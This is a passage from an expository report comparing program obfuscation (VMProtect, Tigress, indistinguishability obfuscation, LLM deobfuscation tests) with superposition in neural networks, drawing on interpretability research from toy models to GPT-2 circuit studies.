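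A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 offers no comparable shortcut. Its code is public, but nobody knows a practical way to find a long random password from its hash. If a program checks a password by comparing its SHA-256 hash with a stored value, an analyst can recover the entire check and still have no better way to find the password than guessing.

The recovered check may be enough for a malware analyst, who mainly wants to know what the program does after it accepts the password. But if the program uses the password as the key to decrypt the code that runs next, an analyst can't recover that code without finding the password or recording a run in which someone enters it.

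### What cryptographers have proved

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak and colleagues (2001) proved that no obfuscator can protect every program so well that its code reveals only what someone could learn by choosing inputs and observing outputs.

The proof begins with two programs that share two long secret numbers, *a* and *b*. Program A returns *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise. Program B takes another program as its input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b*. Someone who can only send inputs to A will almost certainly never guess *a*, so they will see only zeros and cannot distinguish A from a program that always returns 0. Someone who has A's code can distinguish them by giving the code to B, which returns 1 for A but not for the program that always returns 0.

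Obfuscating A does not help, because the obfuscated version must still return *b* on input *a*, so B still returns 1. Barak and colleagues combined the two programs into one and extended the argument. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they constructed programs whose original source anyone can efficiently reconstruct from any working version, but not from inputs and outputs alone.

The impossibility proof uses programs constructed specifically for it to show that no obfuscator can make every program reveal nothing beyond its behaviour. It doesn't rule out protecting a particular secret, such as a password behind a hash, or show that an analyst can break VMProtect quickly. Commercial protectors have the much weaker goal of making analysis take more time and effort.

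Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power should be able to tell which one was obfuscated. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) showed how to construct such an obfuscator from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied and considered plausible.

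An analyst couldn't tell from the obfuscator's output whether it had started from the example function `f` or an equally long version with scrambled arithmetic. The output could still reveal that both versions add and subtract. Even a perfect simplifier would satisfy the definition. A tool that replaced every program with the alphabetically first equivalent program of the same size would produce identical output for both versions of `f`. Such a tool would be far too slow to be practical, but it shows that the guarantee hides differences between equivalent programs without necessarily making them unreadable.

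The guarantee is still useful because if some equivalent program of the same size hides a secret well, the obfuscated original must hide it too. Otherwise, an attacker could tell which program the obfuscator had received by trying to extract the secret.

VMProtect, at least in the version that Sudhir and colleagues tested, does not provide indistinguishability obfuscation. Two functions can behave identically but have different control-flow graphs, and Pushan often recovers the graph exactly, which would reveal which one the developer had protected. Known constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation are much too slow for ordinary software.

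### How language models perform

Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, could recover a password from programs protected with Tigress. The model could use the disassembler IDA Pro and write and run its own scripts, but it could not run the protected program. A second copy of the model supervised each attempt, stopped it if it seemed stuck, and graded the result.

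The researchers prepared 22 versions of one small program. Two attempts failed for technical reasons, leaving 20:

| Protection | Versions evaluated | Passwords recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One transformation | 6 | 4 |
| Two transformations | 6 | 3 |
| Heaviest combinations | 7 | 0 |

The unprotected version took two minutes and cost $0.43. Scrambled arithmetic alone raised the cost only to $0.47, whereas virtualization raised it to $6.00 and the time to 25 minutes. On average, successful attempts cost $2.39 and failed ones $4.83.

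The model made substantial progress in some of its failed attempts. It recovered the handlers and bytecode of one virtual machine in a program protected by two layers of virtualization, but used most of its budget doing so. In a program that generates code while running, it identified the relevant structures but not the constants needed to calculate the password. A larger budget or permission to run the programs might have changed these results.

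The researchers then applied Tigress's strongest settings to six of the protected versions that the model had solved, and it solved all six again. Cost and time rose most for flattening combined with scrambled arithmetic, from $1.47 to $6.60 and from 8 to 35 minutes. Virtualization alone became slightly cheaper to defeat, at $5.07. The model made only one attempt per setting, so small differences like this could be due to chance.

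The program's cipher mixes an eight-character password with numbers derived from a stored seed, and anyone who understands it can easily reverse it. The test therefore measured whether models could recover the cipher and then do this simple inversion. A program that checked a strong password with SHA-256 would have given a different result. A model graded the answers, which matters less because the correct password was known, although the partial scores are less reliable. The failures do not establish a lasting limit, because the test covered only one small program and newer models have appeared since April 2026.

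Elastic Security Labs also used the model to develop three new protections in a one-week project, and the model failed to break the final version of any of them. The researchers thought a skilled person would break such deceptive schemes within five minutes. They concluded that obfuscation can still make automatic analysis of large numbers of files too expensive, even when a model could solve a single important file with more time and guidance.

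*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?*, also from April 2026, covers far more programs but tests older models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It does not include virtualization. Its scores for preserving a program's meaning need a baseline, because obfuscated code that no model has touched already scores highly:

| Code compared with the original | Fake branches: similarity in meaning | Fake branches: estimated reading effort | Replaced instructions: similarity in meaning | Replaced instructions: estimated reading effort |
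|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated, unchanged | 71.04% | 195,900 | 86.15% | 95,600 |
| After DeepSeek-R1 | 69.38% | 72,000 | 81.61% | 69,600 |
| After o1 | 70.27% | 101,200 | 80.11% | 64,500 |

The effort figures come from a formula that counts operators and operands. Both models made the code considerably simpler by this measure but slightly less similar to the original. Nobody can run the decompiled text to check whether the models also removed some of the program's logic.

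## How does superposition hide a network's features?

In a small example of superposition, a network stores five features in two neurons. When only one feature is active, a simple rule identifies it correctly. But some pairs of features, when active together, produce exactly the same neuron activations as a third feature alone.

### Features as overlapping directions

The usual mathematical model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A layer with *m* neurons represents *n* features. On a given input, the list *f* holds the value of each feature, with 0 for every feature that is absent. (This *f* is unrelated to the example function of the earlier sections.) Each feature also has a fixed direction *w*, a list of *m* numbers. The activations *h* are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

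*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

If the directions are the columns of a matrix *W*, this is *h* = *Wf*.

To read feature 1 from the activations, one can take the inner product of *h* and *w*₁, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If every direction has length 1, this gives

*w*₁ · *h* = *f*₁ + (*w*₁ · *w*₂)*f*₂ + … + (*w*₁ · *w*ₙ)*f*ₙ

Everything after *f*₁ is interference. The inner product of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so perpendicular directions don't interfere. But a space of *m* dimensions can contain at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions, so superposition always causes some interference.

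### Five features in two dimensions

The activations of two neurons define a point in a plane. Five features can have evenly spaced directions in that plane, like the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Neighbouring directions then have an inner product of 0.309, and non-adjacent directions have an inner product of −0.809.

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five readouts are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. Four of them should be 0. A ReLU, a common rule that replaces negative numbers with 0, removes the two negative readouts. Adding a bias of −0.309 to every readout before the ReLU removes the other two as well:

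| Feature | Angle | Readout with feature 1 active | After bias and ReLU | Readout with features 1 and 3 active | After bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The bias also reduces the correct readout from 1 to 0.691. A network can compensate by making all directions about 1.2 times as long and changing the bias to −0.447, so that a feature with value 1 again reads as 1. Weaker features still read too low. For example, a value of 0.5 reads as 0.28.

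The last two columns show what happens when features 1 and 3 are active together. They largely cancel each other, so both disappear. Feature 2, which lies between them, appears with a value of 0.309 even though it is inactive. When neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 are both active, each reads as exactly 1 and the others as 0.

Even a better method of reading the neurons may not recover the features. The sum of directions 1 and 3 is exactly 0.618 times direction 2. If features can take any value between 0 and 1, features 1 and 3 at full strength therefore produce the same two activations as feature 2 at 0.618. If all five features are active at full strength, their directions cancel, and the activations are the same as for an input with no active features.

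### Why rare features can share neurons

This arrangement is useful only if features seldom occur together. Suppose each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then 77% of inputs contain none of them, 20% contain exactly one, and 2.3% contain two or more. A network that used each neuron for one feature could not represent the other three, and at least one of those three is present on 14% of inputs.

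Shi and colleagues calculate the trade-off for the smallest possible case, in which two features share one neuron and each is either 0 or 1. The neuron stores *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, so a positive value means feature 1 is active and a negative value means feature 2 is. This fails only when both are active, because they cancel. If each is active with probability *p*, the expected squared error is 2*p*². A network that stores one feature and always reports the other as absent has an expected error of *p*. When *p* is 5%, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005, but when *p* is above 50%, sharing increases the error.

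### What training produces

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. The networks recovered the features as in the pentagon example, with inner products, a bias and a ReLU. Training minimised the squared error, giving more weight to errors on features the researchers had marked as important.

In one experiment, the networks had twenty features and five dimensions. Networks without a ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. Networks with a ReLU did the same when features were always active, but as features became rarer, they stored more of them along overlapping directions. The less important features began to overlap first, often in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

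When Elhage and colleagues gradually varied how rare or important a feature was, the network could switch suddenly between leaving it out, storing it in superposition and storing it in its own dimension.

Training also produced the pentagon for five equally important features, each active 5% of the time. When the researchers made one feature rarer, the others moved towards it and took up some of its space. Once it was rare enough, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two pairs of opposites.

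Elhage and colleagues defined a feature's dimensionality to measure how much space it gets. When all feature directions have length 1, a feature's dimensionality is 1 divided by the sum of its direction's squared inner products with every direction, including itself. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809² = 2.5, so each feature gets two fifths of a dimension, and the five together use both dimensions. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered around a few fractions, including one half for opposite pairs and two fifths for pentagons.

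The arrangement also depends on which features occur together in the data. In these networks, features that often occurred together tended to lie at right angles, where they don't interfere, and features that never occurred together tended to overlap.

Elhage and colleagues generated the data for these experiments, so they knew which features existed and could show directly that training can produce superposition. But they thought the regular shapes might be partly a peculiarity of their model, and said it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks.

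### Rotated features only look mixed

Two neurons can show the easier case described earlier, in which features are rotated but don't overlap. Suppose the neurons store two features at right angles to each other, both turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Feature 1 has the direction (0.707, 0.707) and feature 2 has the direction (−0.707, 0.707). If the features' values are 3 and 1, the neurons hold 1.414 and 2.828. Both neurons are polysemantic, and neither neuron's value matches a feature's value.

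Both features' values can still be recovered exactly from the activations. The inner product of the activations with direction 1 is 3, the value of feature 1, and with direction 2 it is 1, the value of feature 2. The same calculation works for any feature values. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis again.

No rotation does this for the pentagon. Turning all the directions together leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the inner products stay at 0.309 and −0.809 and the interference remains. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions instead of by how neurons respond. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that a single method can read every feature to within a chosen error.

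In the compression networks of Elhage and colleagues, the output depends only on the inner products between feature directions, so rotating all the directions together does not change the network's behavior. In a separate experiment, they applied a ReLU to each hidden neuron, and many features then lined up with single neurons. Polysemantic neurons returned as the features became rarer.

### How the number of dimensions depends on the method of reading

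In a plane, some of any five directions overlap heavily, but a layer with many neurons has more room. In a thousand dimensions, the inner product of two random directions is typically about 0.03. The number of directions that fit with small overlaps grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Small overlaps add up when many features are active. With twenty active features and overlaps of 0.03, the interference could reach about 0.6, more than half the strength of a fully active feature. When features far outnumber the *m* dimensions, the largest overlap can't fall much below 1/√*m*. If *k* features are active at once, the interference can therefore reach about *k*/√*m*. To keep this below a fixed limit, *m* must grow with *k*².

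This calculation assumes that the reader uses each feature's own direction, and a better choice of directions might need fewer dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that for any linear map, meaning any fixed set of reading directions, the number of dimensions must still grow almost as fast as *k*² if the map has to read every combination of *k* active features accurately. It needs to grow only with the logarithm of *n*, the total number of features. A layer can therefore store a huge number of features as long as few are active at once.

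Sparse optimization is more elaborate than a single linear map but needs fewer dimensions. For each input, it searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that could have produced the activations. With suitable feature directions, the number of dimensions it needs grows as *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *k* is the number of active features and *n* is the total number of features. Doubling *k* then roughly doubles the required dimensions, whereas with a single linear map it nearly quadruples them.

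The pentagon isn't suitable in this sense. If features 1 and 3 are both at 1, the search wrongly returns feature 2, because feature 2 at 0.618 produces the same activations with a smaller total. Random directions in enough dimensions avoid such coincidences with high probability.

In the example with two features in one neuron, Shi and colleagues show that the best linear method leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. With a single ReLU, the error relative to that variance approaches zero as the features become rarer. A network may therefore represent a feature even when a linear method fails to read it.

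All these results assume that the reader already knows the feature directions. An analyst of a trained network has to discover them as well.

### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to combine its features into new ones, such as "the text is in French and mentions a dog". For features with values 0 and 1, a ReLU neuron can compute this AND as ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1), which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of a thousand features, with one neuron for each pair, would take 499,500 neurons.

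*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed how pairs of features can share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the features and subtracts 1, so it is active only if at least two of its features are. To read "A and B", one averages all the neurons connected to both A and B.

Suppose there are fifty such neurons, and two of them are also connected to a third feature, C. If only A and B are active, every neuron gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the average is 1. If A and C are active but B is not, 48 neurons give 0 and the other two give 1, so the average is 0.04 instead of the correct 0. This error is called interference, and it shrinks as the layer gets wider.

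With the features supplied separately, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. That power is large, though. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features the leading term alone is about 25 billion, so the result describes growth in very large networks and is no guide to practical sizes. If the features are already in superposition when they reach the layer, the theorem gives a width that grows roughly with the square root of their number. (The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, the two-thirds power.)

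Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit in the other direction. They considered an architecture that can compute any list of *q* ANDs, in any order, given the right weights. The outputs alone have *q*! possible orders, and each order needs different weights, so for a thousand outputs the weights must contain at least log₂(1000!) bits, or about 8,530.

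A layer that connects *m* neurons to *m* others has *m*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* such features, although *m* neurons can store exponentially many. Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to this limit and make no errors, as long as at most two features are active at once.

Hänni and colleagues' construction doesn't break this limit, even though its width grows only with the square root of the number of features. That is far below the square root of the number of pairs, since a thousand features have 499,500 pairs. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to an architecture that must handle every possible list, and a network for one particular task can be much smaller. Hänni and colleagues' network always computes the same complete set of ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify which ones.

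### Do trained toy networks compute in superposition?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example in which training found a way to share neurons. They trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which normally takes two ReLU neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. When features were rare, the networks used the same neurons for several features. In some places, one neuron wrongly increased an unrelated output while another pushed that output below zero, so the final ReLU set it to zero.

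A later example was less clear. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. One possible solution is to compute the ReLU perfectly for 50 features and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this solution would, so Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues then found a flaw in the setup. A connection that carried the input past the neurons had slightly changed the task, so each target included small amounts of the other features as well as the intended ReLU. When the researchers removed these additions, the network's advantage disappeared.

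Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the extra connection. The network again computed only half of the 100 features when trained on the usual squared error, but it computed all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Heimersheim was a co-author of both earlier papers.

The power to which the loss raises each error affects how a network distributes its errors. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on half its features and none on the rest, or an error of 0.8 on all of them. The average squared error is 0.5 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, so training on squared error favours ignoring half the features. The average fourth power is 0.5 in the first case and 0.41 in the second, so training on the fourth power favours spreading the error. Ferreira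 da Silva and Heimersheim found the same effect with every power above 2 that they tried.

They also found that the network does this by activating a different combination of five to seven neurons for each feature, with each neuron belonging to the combinations of ten to twelve features. To check this, they moved the activations produced by one feature to the neurons of another. The strongest output then switched to the second feature for every pair they tested.

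A simplified network that kept these combinations, with three numbers describing the sizes of all its weights, had only 1.13 times the trained network's error. Computing half the features and ignoring the rest gave an error about 28 times as large. Random combinations adjusted to overlap less worked almost as well as the trained ones.

This is good evidence that the small network computes in superposition in a way that resembles the construction by Hänni and colleagues, although its outputs are systematically too low. Language models train on yet another measure of error, the probability they give to the correct next word, so the experiment doesn't show which solution their training favours.

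### Evidence from language models

Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, but Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much superposition contributes to them, compared with rotation or an accident of the random initial weights. They also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked at the texts that most strongly activated individual neurons and found that random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as neurons did. Even a convincing pattern is therefore weak evidence for a feature.

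Reading a combined feature from a network's activations proves little about computation in superposition. Hänni and colleagues showed that a linear method can read the AND of every pair of features from a sufficiently wide layer, even if its weights are random. A researcher who finds a feature for "is in French and mentions a dog" in a language model still has to show that later layers use it.

Researchers can also test for superposition less directly, by checking its predictions. Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of MBA-Blast, studied the final layer of language models, which gives a score to each token (a word or part of a word). These models have many more tokens than dimensions, so the directions for the tokens must overlap. Because random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, Liu and colleagues predicted that the part of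 a model's error that depends on its width (its number of dimensions) would halve when the width doubled. In open language models, it fell by a factor of about 1.9. This result supports their explanation, but they assumed that each token was a feature and did not measure the intermediate layers.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many features a network contains. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from a network's activations, and measured how evenly the activity was spread over those directions. Ten equally active features count as ten, but if one of them accounts for nearly all the activity, the count is close to one. In toy networks with known features, the estimate closely followed the true amount of superposition.

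In networks trained on simple algorithms, the method found no more features than neurons, probably because those features were active too often to share neurons. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the estimated number of features per neuron was highest in the early layers and then declined. These estimates are only as reliable as the directions the autoencoder finds, which may not be the ones the network uses.

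## In what respects is superposition like obfuscation, and in what respects is it not?

Obfuscated programs and networks with superposition are both hard to read partly because the pieces an analyst can see are not the pieces that carry meaning. The two differ in how this mismatch arises, and each difference makes the mismatch easier or harder to undo. Researchers have mostly studied the two subjects separately, so the parallels below are this report's own unless a source is named.

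### One unit with many uses

In a virtualized program, the addition handler always adds. An analyst who knows this still can't tell whether it is adding prices or calculating a memory address, because that depends on which bytecode instruction the interpreter has reached. A neuron also applies one fixed rule to its inputs, and what its value means depends on what else is active.

The pentagon example, with five features in two neurons, shows how this works. Three different inputs give the first neuron the same value:

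| Active feature | Strength | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.309 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.951 |

A polysemantic neuron's activation does not show by itself which feature is present. The other active neurons determine which feature it represents on a given input, and Elhage and colleagues trace the superposition hypothesis back to this idea.

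The context is easier to find in an interpreter than in a network. An interpreter executes one bytecode instruction at a time, and the virtual program counter identifies that instruction exactly. A network has no such counter, and several features can be active at once. In the pentagon, some combinations of features are impossible to tell apart.

Shared units can also mislead an analyst who looks only at their strongest activations. In networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others. The strongest activations of such a neuron came almost entirely from its main feature, while the weaker ones came from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have seen the same pattern in language models. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations may therefore be convincing but incomplete,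 much as a recording of `f(12, 3)` is a correct but incomplete account of `f`.

An analyst also cannot remove a unit after understanding it. Deleting the addition handler would break every addition in the program. In a network, removing a feature's direction is harmless if the other features are perpendicular to it. In the pentagon, removing direction 1 leaves only the second neuron, which the other four features share, with values of 0.951, 0.588, −0.588 and −0.951. Elhage and colleagues explain that this is why the strategy of finding one feature, removing it and looking for the next in what remains fails under superposition.

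### A small network that simulates a larger one

Virtualization is the closest parallel. Elhage and colleagues suggest that trained networks may be "noisily simulating" much larger ones, in which every feature has its own neuron and few neurons are active at once. In their toy experiments, the feature values that the small network compresses stand for the activations of the imagined large one. They also favour defining a "feature" as a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron.

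An interpreter likewise runs a program that does not appear among the processor's instructions. The parts correspond only roughly:

| Virtualized program | Network, if the hypothesis is right | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer's function | The imagined larger network | The function existed before anyone protected it, but nobody has built the larger network |
| Handlers | Neurons that several features share | Handlers run one after another, while the neurons of a layer work together |
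| Bytecode | No separate part | The weights act as both interpreter and bytecode, so an analyst can't read one without the other |
| Virtual program counter | The pattern of activity across the layer | The counter is exact, but the pattern can be ambiguous |

This fits Olah's comparison of a network's architecture to a processor and its weights to a binary. In a virtualized program, the processor runs an interpreter, which runs the hidden function. Similarly, the architecture would run the weights, which would simulate the larger network.

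An analyst with the right dictionary can read both kinds of hidden program. Someone who knows what each handler does can translate the bytecode. According to Elhage and colleagues, someone who knows every feature direction can, with high probability, use sparse optimization to "unfold" the small network's activations into those of the larger one. They call any method that achieves this a solution to superposition, including training a network without superposition.

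The evidence for the simulation hypothesis is limited. An interpreter computes, but Hänni and colleagues object that the early toy models did almost no computation and mostly stored and reconstructed features. A later network, with 50 neurons for 100 functions, looked like a better example, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes that reading. Stronger evidence comes from the variant that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the fourth power of the error, though that network is just as small. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, lists as an open question whether superposition, combined with the idea that features are directions, is the right way to think about computation in networks.

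### Added material and packed material

Obfuscators add fake branches, redundant arithmetic and whole interpreters, so a protected function can have thousands of times as many instructions as the original. Much of deobfuscation is therefore deleting code. If the program becomes shorter and still behaves the same, the analyst is probably making progress.

Superposition instead packs many features into few neurons, so undoing it produces a longer description. The pentagon's two activations become five feature values. This makes recovery harder, because an analyst can't judge progress by whether the description gets shorter and has to look for another sign of success, such as few features being active at once.

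It also means that parts of a network that look like padding may be necessary. Elhage and colleagues found an example in their absolute-value networks. One neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½. It then passes its value to A's output with a weight of ½ and to B's output with a weight of 2:

| Active feature | Neuron's value | Added to A's output | Added to B's output |
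|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| B = −1 | ½ | ¼ (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

Another neuron cancels the large error in the first row by pushing B's output below zero whenever A is active.

This superficially resembles the ransomware "tears", which used ten largely cancelling steps to perform one addition. An analyst could replace those ten steps with one without changing the result, but if a researcher deleted the network's correcting neuron, B's output would be wrong whenever A was active.

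Random choices in the two differ in the same way. A protector assigns random byte codes to its instructions, and an analyst can undo this with a translation table. The network that Hänni and colleagues constructed, by contrast, depends on its random, overlapping selections of features. Dmitry Vaintrob, one of Hänni's co-authors, argues in the essay *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* that such randomness is probably a core part of a network's program, as random hashes are in some efficient algorithms. If so, an analyst could not remove it as noise.

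Loki is the closest to packing, since it merges several operations into each handler. But with the correct key, the unwanted operations are multiplied by exactly zero. When a feature is read from a network, inactive features also add nothing, but other active features add interference.

### Exact programs and approximate features

An obfuscated program has to produce the same output as the original, which gives the analyst a strict test for any proposed simplification. A single mismatch in output disproves the simplification, and a solver can sometimes prove that no mismatch exists.

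A trained network also computes a definite function, apart from small rounding errors, but a description of that function in terms of features is approximate. In the adjusted version of the pentagon, a feature with a true value of 0.5 reads as 0.28, even with the correct directions. If a description of a real network predicts slightly wrong outputs, the description may be false, or it may be correct and the error due to interference. Researchers have to decide how much error to accept. This makes recovery harder, mainly because success is harder to confirm.

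Approximation may also make a network easier to study than some protected code. A network whose features survive interference probably doesn't depend on the exact value of each activation. A researcher can strengthen one feature slightly and often expect the output to change gradually, so even an imprecise edit gives useful information. In contrast, VMProtect 2 changes its decryption key after every value, so one wrong value corrupts every value decrypted after it. This advantage is inferred from how the two systems work, and no experiment has compared them directly.

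### Whether there is an original to recover

An obfuscator starts from an existing program, so there is a fact about what the original was, even though the analyst may never see it. Researchers who obfuscate their own programs can compare a deobfuscation tool's output with the original.

A trained network may have no corresponding list of features. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and did not fully commit to any of them. Olah illustrates part of the difficulty by comparing a "car detector" with a "car and cat detector". Both respond to a property of the image, but the second seems to be an arbitrary mixture rather than a real unit. A definition that counts every property of the input as a feature can't distinguish the two, while one that relies on human judgment excludes features that people don't understand.

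Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary-learning methods, which include sparse autoencoders, can find interpretable features even in a network without superposition. A researcher could therefore get a clear, plausible list of features that are not the ones the network packed into its neurons. The lack of a known original makes recovery harder and may leave some questions without a single correct answer.

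A protector can produce many different copies of one program, and whatever the copies share is evidence about the original. Researchers can partly replicate this by training several networks from different random starting weights and looking for what recurs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) did this for attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Heads that focus on the immediately preceding token emerged at similar times, after roughly 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens, but where they formed varied considerably between starting points.

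Because of such variation, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns that researchers who find a circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) in a model trained on disease data should not treat it as an account of the disease itself until other trainings of the same model reproduce it.

### Training has no reader to defeat

Developers add fake dispatch loops and self-modifying code because they expect someone to analyze the program. Ordinary training only reduces a network's errors on its data, so it does not favour traps for analysts. It also limits how far features can overlap, because interference causes errors, whereas a software company may accept code that runs hundreds of times slower in exchange for protection. Both differences make the network's features easier to recover. A developer could also train a network to conceal a behaviour deliberately, and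 reading that network would be much closer to deobfuscation.

Because superposition has no designer, however, its analysts cannot exploit a designer's habits. People who write obfuscators reuse their own work. The malware X-Tunnel contained only two kinds of opaque predicate, and VMProtect 2 kept its virtual program counter in the same register in every program. An analyst who discovers such a habit can use it thousands of times.

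Training provides no set of templates to discover. The toy networks did form regular shapes such as pentagons and opposite pairs, but Elhage and colleagues are much less certain that this geometry occurs in real networks than that superposition does. An analyst can buy a protector and run known code through it, and researchers can do something similar by training networks on tasks whose features they have chosen. But the protector will treat the next program in much the same way, while researchers can't assume that training on a different task will give similar results.

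### A network trained on relabelled tokens

In their June 2025 paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Marcos Florencio and Thomas Barton tried to measure directly how obfuscation affects interpretability. They considered the case where people send private text to a language model on someone else's server. Encrypting the whole computation is slow, so engineers have proposed faster schemes that shuffle or transform the numbers inside the model. Attackers have broken several of them.

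Florencio and Barton used a simple form of shuffling. A language model receives each token as a number, and they randomly reassigned these numbers once for the entire vocabulary. They then trained a network from scratch on ten billion relabelled tokens of educational web text. The network had the same design as GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI with 124 million parameters, and they compared it with the standard GPT-2 small.

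The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The correct answer is "Mary", and the researchers measured how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John". They used two methods to find which of the model's 12 layers and 144 attention heads produced this difference.

Heads and layers add their results to a running total, from which the model calculates the scores, so logit attribution can measure how much each head directly raised or lowered the score of "Mary" relative to "John". In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on an altered sentence that leads to the wrong answer. The researcher then copies one activation from the first run into the second and measures how far the correct answer recovers. This also captures effects that pass through later layers.

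In the results, "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero:

| Measurement | Standard GPT-2 small | Network with relabelled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contributions of heads | 9.6 and 9.9 help most; 10.7 and 11.10 do the most harm | Same overall pattern |
| Patching the running total | Little relevant change after layer 8 | Layers 9 to 11 continue to change it |
| Patching attention layers | Layers 7 to 9 matter most | Layers 8 to 10 become more important |
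| Patching single heads | 9.6 and 9.9 clearly help | 9.6 and 9.9 no longer help consistently; more heads do harm |

Florencio and Barton concluded that the main circuit survives, but obfuscation spreads the computation out and makes later layers do extra work. They think this makes detailed reverse engineering harder without affecting the model's overall performance.

Relabelling is unlikely to have caused these changes. A token's number only selects a row in a table of vectors, and the attention heads receive only the vectors. Suppose "Mary" is number 10 and "John" is number 20, and the relabelling swaps them. Before training, both rows contain random values, so neither word gains or loses anything from the swap. Training then adjusts row 20 for "Mary" just as it would otherwise have adjusted row 10.

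Published proofs support each part of this argument. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) shows that if someone relabels the vocabulary and reorders the model's input and output tables to match, the model gives every relabelled text the same probability as before. Training preserves this equivalence. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) proves that if the parameters start in a different order, the training algorithm Adam produces the same results in that order. Florencio and Barton used AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and the shrinking doesn't depend on the order of the rows either.

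*On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) proves a similar result for simpler, fully connected networks whose starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution. None of these papers examined the relabelling experiment, but together their results predict its outcome. Two trainings that use the same data in the same order, from starting tables that differ only by the relabelling, should produce the same network with its rows rearranged, apart from rounding errors. If the starting weights are unrelated, the networks should differ only as much as those from any two ordinary trainings.

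The two models in the study also had different starting weights and training data. OpenAI trained its version on web pages linked from Reddit, while Florencio and Barton used educational text. They used the standard model's score on a commonsense test to decide when to stop training, but similar scores do not imply similar internal arrangements. They describe no control network trained on their own data with the usual token numbers, so the changes could come entirely from the data, the starting weights or the length of training.

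Even the reported similarity is puzzling. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads and their weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. If two heads in layer 9 of a separately trained network performed most of the computation for the task, the chance that they would be numbers 6 and 9 would be one in 66. The patching result, in which those two heads lose their special role, is closer to what one would expect from a network trained from a new random start.

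Averaging over prompts can also blend different mechanisms, even if no token has been relabeled. Florencio and Barton used each sentence in two versions, one with the first name as the correct answer and one with the second. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small carries different signals for these two orders, while head 5.9 carries nearly the same signal for both. The model has several families of circuits for the task rather than one universal circuit.

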